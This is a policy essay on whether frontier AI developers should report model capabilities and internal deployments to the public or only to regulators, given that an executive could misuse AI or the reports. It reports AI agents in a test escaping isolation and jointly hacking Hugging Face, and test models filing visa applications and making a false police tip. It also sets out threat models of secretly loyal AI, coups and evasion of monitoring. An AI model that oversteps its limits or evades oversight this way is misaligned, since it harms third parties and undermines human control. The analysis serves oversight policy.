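# Public versus regulator-only disclosure of powerful AI when the government may be the abuser

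## The choice between telling the public and telling a regulator

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers increasingly want these companies to report what their models can do and how they use the models themselves, and any such rule has to settle who gets the report. Under regulator-only disclosure, the developer sends the report in confidence to a government body, which does not publish it. Under public disclosure, anyone may read the report, whether the developer or a government body publishes it. Under hybrid disclosure, some facts are published and the rest are sent in confidence to one or more recipients. A recipient is any person or body entitled to receive a report, such as an agency, a legislative committee, a court or an auditor.

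Most regulators belong to the executive, which consists of the head of government and the departments, agencies and forces that take orders from that person. Sending a regulator a confidential report is sensible when the danger comes from the companies. But if the head of government is misusing AI, the report goes to the abuser or to a captured recipient, a body that handles reports the way the executive wants.

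### What happens inside the companies

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that the developer keeps exclusively for itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes models sold to the public, because they may do sensitive work inside the company, such as helping to train their successors. The broader definition is safer for a disclosure rule, because under the narrower one a company could exempt a model by releasing it.

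The internal version of a model often differs from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and use for research. Companies can also give an internal model permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading proprietary code, changing experimental code and launching training runs. Internal use can bring large benefits. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the Astra model had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that the jump in productivity had brought some plans forward by six months (post reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty, 2026). Such an advantage gives a company a reason to keep its best model to itself for longer, and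 Stix and colleagues expect that some systems will only ever be used internally.

Outsiders have very little information about AI systems that companies use only internally. When a company releases a product, users complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors write about it. Internal deployment produces none of these signals, as Kwon and Casper point out, so a regulator cannot work out on its own which internal systems exist or what they can do. The regulator needs this information to oversee the company, but only oversight could compel the company to provide it. Internal models also change continuously, so they have no release dates that could trigger a duty to report. California and New York already require quarterly summaries about internal use, but these are confidential and need not include the underlying test data.

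Beyond that, what the public learns is haphazard. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. This serious information about unreleased models reached readers of the news site Axios because people chose to talk to a reporter.

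### The case for telling only a regulator

Companies have a legitimate commercial objection to publishing. Charnock and colleagues note that the share of computing power a company gives to its internal models can reveal its research strategy, and that details of a model's lineage can alert competitors to a new training run well before release. Publication might also speed up a race, since a company that sees a rival shift computing power to internal research may feel compelled to do the same.

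A recent case shows how much evidence a public report can leave out. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of what Anthropic had METR remove before publication. The removed passages contained a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A confidential report to a regulator could have included all of the removed evidence.

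Security provides a similar argument for confidentiality. A detailed account of how a company monitors its internal models would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that this could include a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A company that admits its models work for long stretches with little human review risks bad press, so it has a reason to be vague in public. Confidentiality only partly solves this problem, because the regulator may also dislike what it reads.

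The choice also affects who reads the disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American governments' testing institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters meant to catch harmful requests. The testers found several ways through, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards across many kinds of request), and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters. No member of the public could have done this from a published summary. But Charnock and colleagues also describe how David Rein of METR, which is not a government body, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. The benefit comes from skilled people with confidential access, and a regulator is one way of supplying them.

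Much of the literature treats government as the natural recipient of sensitive details. Stix and colleagues recommend "targeted transparency" towards cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They are worried about a company that accumulates power undetected until it disrupts democratic institutions, and a government agency is an obvious check on a company. They mention that companies might one day merge with a government project but don't discuss the consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a similar international commitment, with baseline transparency for the public and further detail for "trusted actors", including the developers' home governments. That arrangement depends on those governments being trustworthy.

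Charnock and colleagues would often accept telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model relates to public ones, and telling everyone else a little later. A release rule is a condition under which confidential information becomes public, and whoever controls it has considerable power over what the public learns.

### The case for telling everyone

Public disclosure does not depend on an honest executive, because officials cannot withhold a fact once it is public, and nobody has to take their word for what the report contained.

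Cotra (2026) makes a related argument about outside evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra's concern there is humans losing control of AI rather than governments abusing it, but the same reasoning applies. If evaluators report only a general verdict on a company, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly ones. The public would have to trust a regulator just as blindly if it read everything in confidence and then announced that all was well. Cotra adds that publication brings in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe and have much less to gain from speed than company staff do. It also lets companies learn about each other's safety practices, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Cotra accepts that redaction and limited staff time prevent perfect transparency.

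Publication can still inform the public when some of the evidence must stay private. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything, and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. This let readers learn that a well-informed outsider disagreed with the company, and roughly how much the missing material mattered, without seeing the evidence themselves.

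Some proposals would go much further than reports. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the model has been available to the public for at least 90 days. The AI Futures Project's plan for "total research transparency", which Cotra discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), would open nearly all AI research to everyone.

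Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, make the argument that bears most directly on government in their TIME essay *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but both thought it conceivable that companies would build world-changing AI systems almost entirely in secret. Only the companies and, perhaps, the top of the American government would then know about the systems, an imbalance the essay calls "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government." Citizens cannot deliberate about something they do not know exists, and they may pass clueless laws, or none when some were needed. Because Ball and Kokotajlo count senior officials among the possible holders of the secret, a report that goes only to senior officials does not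 solve the problem they describe.

They proposed four measures:

- When a developer first observes a novel and major capability, as its own safety plan measures it, the public learns that the capability exists. The developer does not have to reveal how it got there.
- Developers publish the model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave.
- Developers publish their safety cases, the arguments for why a model will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary. The purpose is comment from outside, and no regulator has to approve them.
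- The law protects employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks.

Disclosing that a capability exists, but not the method behind it, answers much of the trade-secret objection, though competitors still learn that the capability is possible. Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that the federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement, which would let the company stay anonymous. This suggestion looks weak if the government may be the abuser, because the institute was part of the executive, and an abusive executive could hold the announcement back. A developer that publishes directly avoids that risk but loses its anonymity.

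### How a government could misuse AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of what leaders might do with such an advantage. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove that dependence, and it identifies three risk factors.

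One risk is an AI workforce loyal to institutional leaders. In one scenario, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put presidential directives first, with minimal checks for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that current American law might well allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to follow the commander in chief.

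Another is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group that is trained into an AI system. The Forethought report considers an executive at an AI company the most likely culprit, though a government official or a foreign adversary could also be responsible. A model with a secret loyalty could help build later models and pass the loyalty on to them, and a ministry or an army could eventually use one of those models. Auditors might miss the loyalty because the developer has much stronger AI than they do, or because they see too little of the training data. In April 2025 the report judged that it would still be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed.

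Disclosure most directly affects the remaining risk factor, exclusive access. A few people might gain sole use of the best AI for hacking, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy. Ordinary caution makes this more likely, since developers will restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer and fewer people. A head of state can also demand access on grounds of national security. Those with access may be able to hide how good their systems are.

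All of this is a forecast. The paper assumes AI far more capable than anything available when it was written, and the two risk factors about loyalty also require that key institutions already use AI. The paper supports its forecast with arguments, invented scenarios, the history of ordinary coups, and laboratory demonstrations of models that conceal their aims.

A milder kind of abuse requires less capable AI. A head of state can gradually weaken checks and balances by filling courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples in the AXRP interview. Governments also have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. According to the Forethought paper, cheap AI labour would make it much easier to enforce laws selectively against opponents and to widen surveillance. AI could also replace employees who would have stalled or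 blown the whistle, which is especially worrying in a body like an electoral commission. This kind of abuse may be harder to cover with a disclosure rule, because each step can be lawful and so might never trigger a duty to report accidents and violations.

### Whose conduct the report describes

A report on advanced AI may describe what developers do with their own models or what the government does with AI. Whether the report goes to the public or to a regulator has very different effects in the two cases.

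A report on a developer's own conduct might cover which models it runs internally, what they can do, and how much of their work a human reviews. Even a fairly self-interested president has a motive to read that carefully. In another Forethought scenario, the head of a national AI project has combat robots surround the White House. Regulator-only disclosure can work against a danger like that with an executive of ordinary virtue, but it stops working when the executive colludes with the developer or wants the capability for itself.

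A report could also cover the government's own use of AI, including which agencies have which models, for what purposes, with how much computing power, and what the models should do when an order conflicts with the law. Developers will know some of this because they supply the models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a government buying AI needs information from its suppliers to check its own use, and a department acting in good faith would want it. But a confidential report to a regulator inside the executive offers almost no protection against abuse by the executive, because one presidential appointee would be reading about what another is doing, and the president may be able to dismiss both.

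Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want transparency about who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. For high-stakes uses, such as military ones, they would give the information to trusted external actors and publish redacted versions. If a government centralises frontier development in its own project, as some in Washington have urged, there is no longer a distinction between information about the models and information about the government.

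### Sole possession

Publishing a fact ends an abusive executive's exclusive access to it, although a president can still read it on the company's website.

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into military networks. If it tells nobody, the executive branch doesn't know, and neither does anyone else. If it tells only a regulator, the executive can demand access to the model, and the people who would object won't know about it. When the executive is abusive, that is arguably worse than silence. If the developer publishes only the fact that the model can do this, the executive can still demand access, but legislators, judges, military officers and rival companies can ask who has the model and on what terms. The drawback is that foreign governments and criminals also learn that the capability exists.

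Publication also lets everyone know that everyone else can know the same fact, which separate private briefings cannot do. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by expectations. Soldiers who dislike a new regime go along with it because each believes that the others already have. Davidson does not apply this point to disclosure rules, but it seems to fit. Ten legislators who each get a confidential briefing may similarly be unsure who else knows and who would back them if they spoke.

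Public disclosure gives courts, legislatures and voters the chance to act, but it does little good where they no longer can or will. In the scenario above, the president fills the executive branch with loyal AI in full public view and succeeds anyway.

Some facts are dangerous for the executive to have at all, and publishing them does not reduce that danger. The clearest example is the names of staff who refuse orders. The Forethought paper describes human reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power. If a report named the engineers who would not strip the legal safeguards out of a government model, or the officials who would not use the altered model, an abusive executive could use the report as a list of people to replace. The executive would get the names whether the report was published or sent only to a regulator, though sending it to a regulator would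 be less visible. The same applies to the identity of a whistleblower, and to any description of a safeguard precise enough to show an official how to switch it off.

A rule can deal with some of this by asking only how many people refused and what they refused to do, without ever collecting their names. If someone outside the company does need the details, the recipients have to be chosen carefully. When publication is unsafe, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would share information with many of the project's own employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and independent auditors. Their list is meant to stop any small group, including company bosses, from seizing power, so including the executive makes sense. But the names of people who defied the executive have to be kept from its officials and from any safety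 institute that answers to them.

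## Finding out who receives the reports under current rules

Anyone who wants better recipients for these reports has to know which agency the current statute names and who controls that agency. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives summaries of AI risk. It is part of the governor's office, and the governor appoints its director.

Finding out who receives a report involves following it from the company to its last reader. The first step is to check which events require a report, since the rules may not cover every model. The next is to identify the first recipient and the deadline. The recipient may have power to forward the report or a duty to publish a summary, and the report may be exempt from public-records law, which lets anyone ask to see government documents. It also matters who can appoint, instruct and dismiss the head of the receiving body. The definitions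 and closing provisions need equally close reading because they often contain exceptions or let a company satisfy the duty by reporting to somebody else.

Even a careful reading of the law can miss an informal reporting arrangement. The federal centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

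### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires these large developers to publish some documents and send others to the state.

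A large developer must post a "frontier AI framework" on its website, explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact these documents, but they publish them directly, without going through an official. "Deploying" a model means making it available to a third party, so a company never has to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps entirely to itself.

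Accidents are reported through a separate process. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force, within 24 hours. The office must review what developers send. Either it or the state's Attorney General may forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but neither has to. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature is certain to receive only a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027.

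Few events count as critical safety incidents. They are:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

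A case from July 2026 shows how much can fall outside the list. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet together and coordinated to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the state laws do not cover the incident. That seems right, because without deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, only the clause on deception could apply, and breaking into another company is different from deceiving one's developer.

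The summaries of risk from internal use, the most secretive part of a company's work, have the fewest readers. Every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it gives in writing, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, which the governor controls, a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models. Only staff in the office with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from the Public Records Act. The office's yearly report to the Legislature covers incidents but not internal use. The forwarding clause lists incident reports and employees' reports but not the internal-use summaries, so the office has no express power to pass them to legislators. The Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately from the governor, can sue a company that fails to send a summary but doesn't routinely receive a copy.

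### How the internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models. According to the California Assembly's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), which covers the bill as amended on September 5, 2025, recent amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

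Other items on the list also weakened the bill. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, and exempted lawful activity of the federal government. Illinois has since passed an independent audit requirement that starts in 2028.

The analysis gives no reason for making the assessments confidential, but the statute and the lobbying around it suggest some. The California Legislature formally found that public disclosure of such information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected after the amendment. In a letter partly reproduced in the analysis of *SB 53*, they called quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that the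 Office of Emergency Services would have to protect them from cybercriminals and foreign adversaries. Anthropic supported the bill and described the confidential summaries as useful. The danger discussed is someone breaking in, and nobody in these passages considers an official who is authorized to read the reports and misuses them.

After the amendment, the public can read how a company promises to manage the risks of its internal models, because that is part of the published framework, but only the state sees a summary of what the company found when it assessed those risks.

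### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law, including the requirement to publish frameworks and transparency reports and the definition of a critical safety incident.

The reports go to an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, whose superintendent is appointed by the governor. The department has given the job to its Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The new AI unit answers to Attorney General Letitia James, who, like California's attorney general, is elected separately from the governor.

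Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. This is much faster than California requires, and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls it a marked departure from the Californian law. Companies must submit summaries of risk from internal use every three months, as in California, but they need the office's agreement to follow a different schedule.

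The New York State Senate's text also lets the office send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governmental entities, and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. Both are exempt from the state's public-records law, even after the office forwards them. From 2028 the office must also write a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, and anything else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This report goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of two committees, so the opposition receives its own copy even if the governor's party also controls the legislature.

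Narayan proposes using the forwarding power more widely. New York could share confidential safety reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, without new legislation. Officials who answer to several different governors, probably of both parties, would then hold the same report, and no single governor could keep it from all of them. But an office under New York's governor would still decide whether to share. The clause's phrase "other governmental entities" is also broad enough to include federal agencies, so the report could go to the president's officials too.

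The office can also make rules, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements. A superintendent who favors disclosure could use this power to publish more than the statute now requires, though a successor could presumably reverse the change.

### What the state laws leave out about the federal government

State officials in California and New York do not take orders from the president, so they are valuable recipients if the president is the suspected abuser. But both states' laws leave out much of what those officials would need to know.

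Each law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government." A company that supplies a model to a federal agency therefore has no duty to report the dangers of the agency's lawful use. Unlawful use is still covered in principle, but the company would first have to conclude that its government customer was breaking the law, and then report that to a state official.

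Removing that exclusion would help less than it seems, because both laws define catastrophic risk as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a single incident in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. A president who used AI to watch opponents or enforce the law selectively would create no reportable risk under either law.

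California's Senate Bill No. 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal department could add a secrecy term to its contract that forbids the company from reporting certain work to the state. A court might read "strictly" narrowly and allow most reports, but by reporting, the company would risk its relationship with an important customer. New York's law has no such clause.

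California and New York may each accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own incident reporting if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. In California, the federal rule need not require reports to the state, so if the Office of Emergency Services designated one, a developer could report incidents only to the federal government and the state would lose its copy. The New York State Senate's text avoids this by requiring developers who use the federal substitute to send the state the same reports at the same time. Anyone drafting a similar law would do well to copy this clause, because it means someone outside the president's control still receives the reports.

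### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting wrote in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the underlying duties on August 2, 2026, for instance by requesting information or access to models.

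Companies that sign send their reports to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, and these are much fuller than the American summaries. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the timetable:

- The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the company's safety framework within five business days of the company confirming it.
- A model report is due by the time the company places the model on the European market. The AI Office may accept it up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.
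- For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.
- Serious incidents have deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These reports also go to national authorities where applicable.

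Two items in these documents bear directly on government abuse. A company has to describe in its framework whether and how governments influence its decisions to develop, release or use a model. Neither American state requires this. In its model report, the company describes how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced models may differ. The Code also covers a wider range of harms. Samwald and colleagues list risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power among the examples companies should draw on when looking for systemic risks. But a company analyses such a risk in depth only after deciding that it applies to its model.

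Like California's transparency report, the model report is required only when a model is released. A model that never reaches the European market needs no report of its own, although the forward-looking passages may give the AI Office some warning of it.

The public gets less than the full reports. Companies publish summaries of the framework and the model report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards from these summaries. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act apply to the full reports.

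The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Code does not provide for copies to go to the European Parliament or a court. If an American president were misusing an American company's model, the AI Office would be well informed, and the president could neither appoint nor dismiss its officials. The Office would be a weaker check on the Commission itself, though the Commission commands no army or police force. The main weakness in the American case is that companies may redact model reports where national security laws that bind them require it. An American administration could therefore classify a test result, or the details of a military version of a model, and so keep them out of the copy sent to Brussels.

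### What goes to the federal executive

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the government produces much of the important information itself. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The decision belongs to the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying and protects military communications, and follows a classified benchmarking process that measures the model's hacking abilities. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not create a licensing requirement.

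The resulting assessments can go to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order names no recipient in Congress, the courts or the states, and provides for no public summary. Everyone it gives a role in judging the models works for the president, from the NSA director and the Treasury secretary to White House staff. Public-records requests would achieve little, because the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified material and trade secrets.

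The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that major developers could decline to take part. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Earlier agreements, which gave a federal standards body access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency either. The briefing also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, so companies may doubt that their cooperation is voluntary.

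The detailed framework that followed is even harder to trace. The White House showed it to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so they have had to rely on memory, Axios reported in September. People familiar with the process still had basic questions, including who would have access to the models and who would review them. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the scheme. Under this framework, citizens cannot learn the rule that determines who reads the information, and apparently neither can some of the companies supplying it.

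In October the administration said that reporting accidents was no longer voluntary. During testing, one of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, and another incident involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police about a murder. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, responded that companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that the process is "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

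The statement is very thin as a disclosure rule. It does not define an incident, cite a statute, or set a deadline beyond "immediately". Curi and colleagues note that it also left enforcement and penalties unclear. It does not clearly specify who should receive the reports, though Anthropic had contacted the task force, which is led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with co-chairs from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The task force told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and with the bodies affected, but that demand concerned a company's embarrassing accident, and the task force made no similar promise about incidents in which the government itself misuses a model.

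### Registers of the government's own AI use

The rules so far mostly cover what companies do. The usual way to disclose the government's own use of AI is a public register, in which each department reports on itself.

American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI, but it excludes national security uses, including those of the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, three days after Executive Order 14409 the president issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The inventory can help someone find out how a benefits office sorts its claims, but not whether an intelligence agency has begun using a new model on Americans.

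Canada's federal register lists 409 AI systems, which anyone can look up without asking an official. An international comparison found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of the AI systems their governments use.

If a register omits a system, people who have encountered it at work or at a government office can notice. But the executive is the register's only source, and it decides what counts as a system and what is too sensitive to list. A supplier's report could serve as a check, but the American state laws don't require one, and the exceptions for lawful federal activity and federal contracts favor less reporting.

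### The rules side by side

The table treats a recipient as outside the executive if it takes no orders from the head of government who controls the first recipient.

| Rule and report | First recipient and deadline | What is public | Public-records status | Who controls the recipient | Certain reader outside that executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: frameworks and transparency reports | Everyone; transparency reports by the time of deployment | The documents, with redactions | Already public | Nobody | The public |
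| SB 53: incidents | California Office of Emergency Services; 15 days (an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk) | No individual reports | Exempt | Governor | Legislature, but only anonymised totals |
| SB 53: risk from internal use | Same office; every three months or on the company's own schedule | Nothing | Exempt | Governor | None |
| RAISE Act: incidents | New York Department of Financial Services; 72 hours (an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk) | No individual reports | Exempt | Governor, through the superintendent | Leaders of both parties, but only anonymised totals |
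| RAISE Act: risk from internal use | Same department; every three months or on an agreed schedule | Nothing | Exempt | Governor, through the superintendent | None, unless the office forwards the summary |
| EU Code: model reports | AI Office; by the time of market release | A summary, where necessary | Confidential under Article 78 | European Commission | None for the full report |
| EU Code: serious incidents | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities; 2 to 15 days | No individual reports | Confidential under Article 78 | European Commission; national authorities vary | None certain |
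| Executive Order 14409: model access and assessments | NSA and other federal agencies; up to 30 days before release to other partners | Nothing | Classified material and trade secrets exempt | President | None |
| White House demand: incidents | Apparently the Super Intelligence Force; "immediately" | Whatever companies disclose | No special rule | President | The public and affected bodies in Anthropic's case; no standing arrangement |
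| US federal inventory: government's own use | Everyone; yearly | Uses outside national security | Already public | President | The public, for the listed uses |

Executive Order 14409 is the clearest case of a rule with no guaranteed reader outside the executive. The president's officials can keep its assessments to themselves and share only what they choose. California's internal-use summaries are nearly as closed, but the governor's officials hold them instead of the president's. In New York, the governor's appointee decides whether summaries go to the elected attorney general or another state. In Europe, the full model reports stay inside the Commission, but outsiders can read and question the published summaries.

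A state office is independent of the president but not of its governor. Governors have their own police forces and budgets, and a governor who misused AI could expect the state's confidential reports to go to an agency the governor controls. The officials in the California and New York offices are the only American officials in the table whom the White House cannot dismiss. But because of the federal exceptions, companies need to tell them almost nothing about what the White House does with AI.

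## Checking whether the executive could bury or exploit a confidential report

The name of the body that receives a report does not reveal whether the executive can control it. A drafter can find out by asking five questions:

- Who appoints the head of the body?
- Who funds it?
- Who can dismiss its head, and does anyone else have to agree?
- Who can order it to stay silent, for instance by classifying its work?
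- Who else may read its files?

The powers to dismiss and to silence matter most, because an executive can use them within hours of learning that an unwelcome report is coming. Control over appointments and budgets works more slowly. A director may prove more honest than the president who chose them, and a body that will lose its funding next year can still publish this year. The question about files covers a separate danger, which is that even a body the executive cannot silence may give the executive the report, as New York's office could under its power to forward reports to "other governmental entities".

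Statutes settle these questions only in part, so anyone judging an existing recipient should also look at what happened the last time the recipient wanted to publish something and the executive objected.

### The president's power to dismiss

The American president can probably now dismiss almost anyone who runs a federal agency. Congress had long tried to make some agencies independent by putting a group of commissioners in charge and letting the president remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved that arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair business practices. On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal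 Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to a single president, so the president must be free to remove any officer who exercises part of it.

The decision directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections against removal, and the Congressional Research Service considers those precarious too. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection the same day. The Court left open whether a president can personally remove lower officials appointed by an agency head. Even if a president cannot, those officials have little protection, because the president can tell the agency head to remove them and dismiss the agency head for refusing.

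A new federal AI commission modelled on the FTC would therefore not count as a recipient outside the executive. A body that only received and published reports might count, because the powers the Court treated as executive were making regulations, deciding cases and suing on the government's behalf. But the Court declined to say exactly where executive power ends, so a drafter would be unwise to rely on the distinction.

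Congress can still set procedures, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules about how agencies do their work. So Congress may be unable to protect an official who wants to publish a report from being fired, but it can probably make publication a legal duty. A more obedient successor would then have to break the law to withhold the report.

Presidents do sometimes break such laws. Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal agencies, and the law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing one. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 of them without giving the notice or the reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes how a two-sentence email cited "changing priorities" and the agencies then cut off the inspectors'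 access to devices, networks and buildings. TribLive reported that government lawyers argued the president needed no cause and did not have to wait 30 days.

Judge Ana Reyes thought it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, according to GovExec's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, partly because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The case continues.

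For a disclosure rule, losing network access may matter more than losing the job. An inspector general who held a developer's report that evening would have had no chance to send it to Congress. A second recipient therefore needs its own copy before the first is fired or locked out.

### Four ways to misuse a report

An executive that controls the agency receiving a confidential report can bury the report by classifying it, ignoring it or ordering staff not to discuss it. Publication solves this problem for the facts it covers, provided the developer, not the agency, publishes them.

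The executive can also use the capability that the report describes. Publication would not prevent this, but it would let outsiders ask who has access, as with the model that could break into military networks.

The executive can also punish the company that sent the report, for example by cancelling its contracts or restricting its products. Publishing the report does not prevent this, because officials can still read it. But officials usually have to give a reason for a punishment, and outsiders can compare that reason with the published facts.

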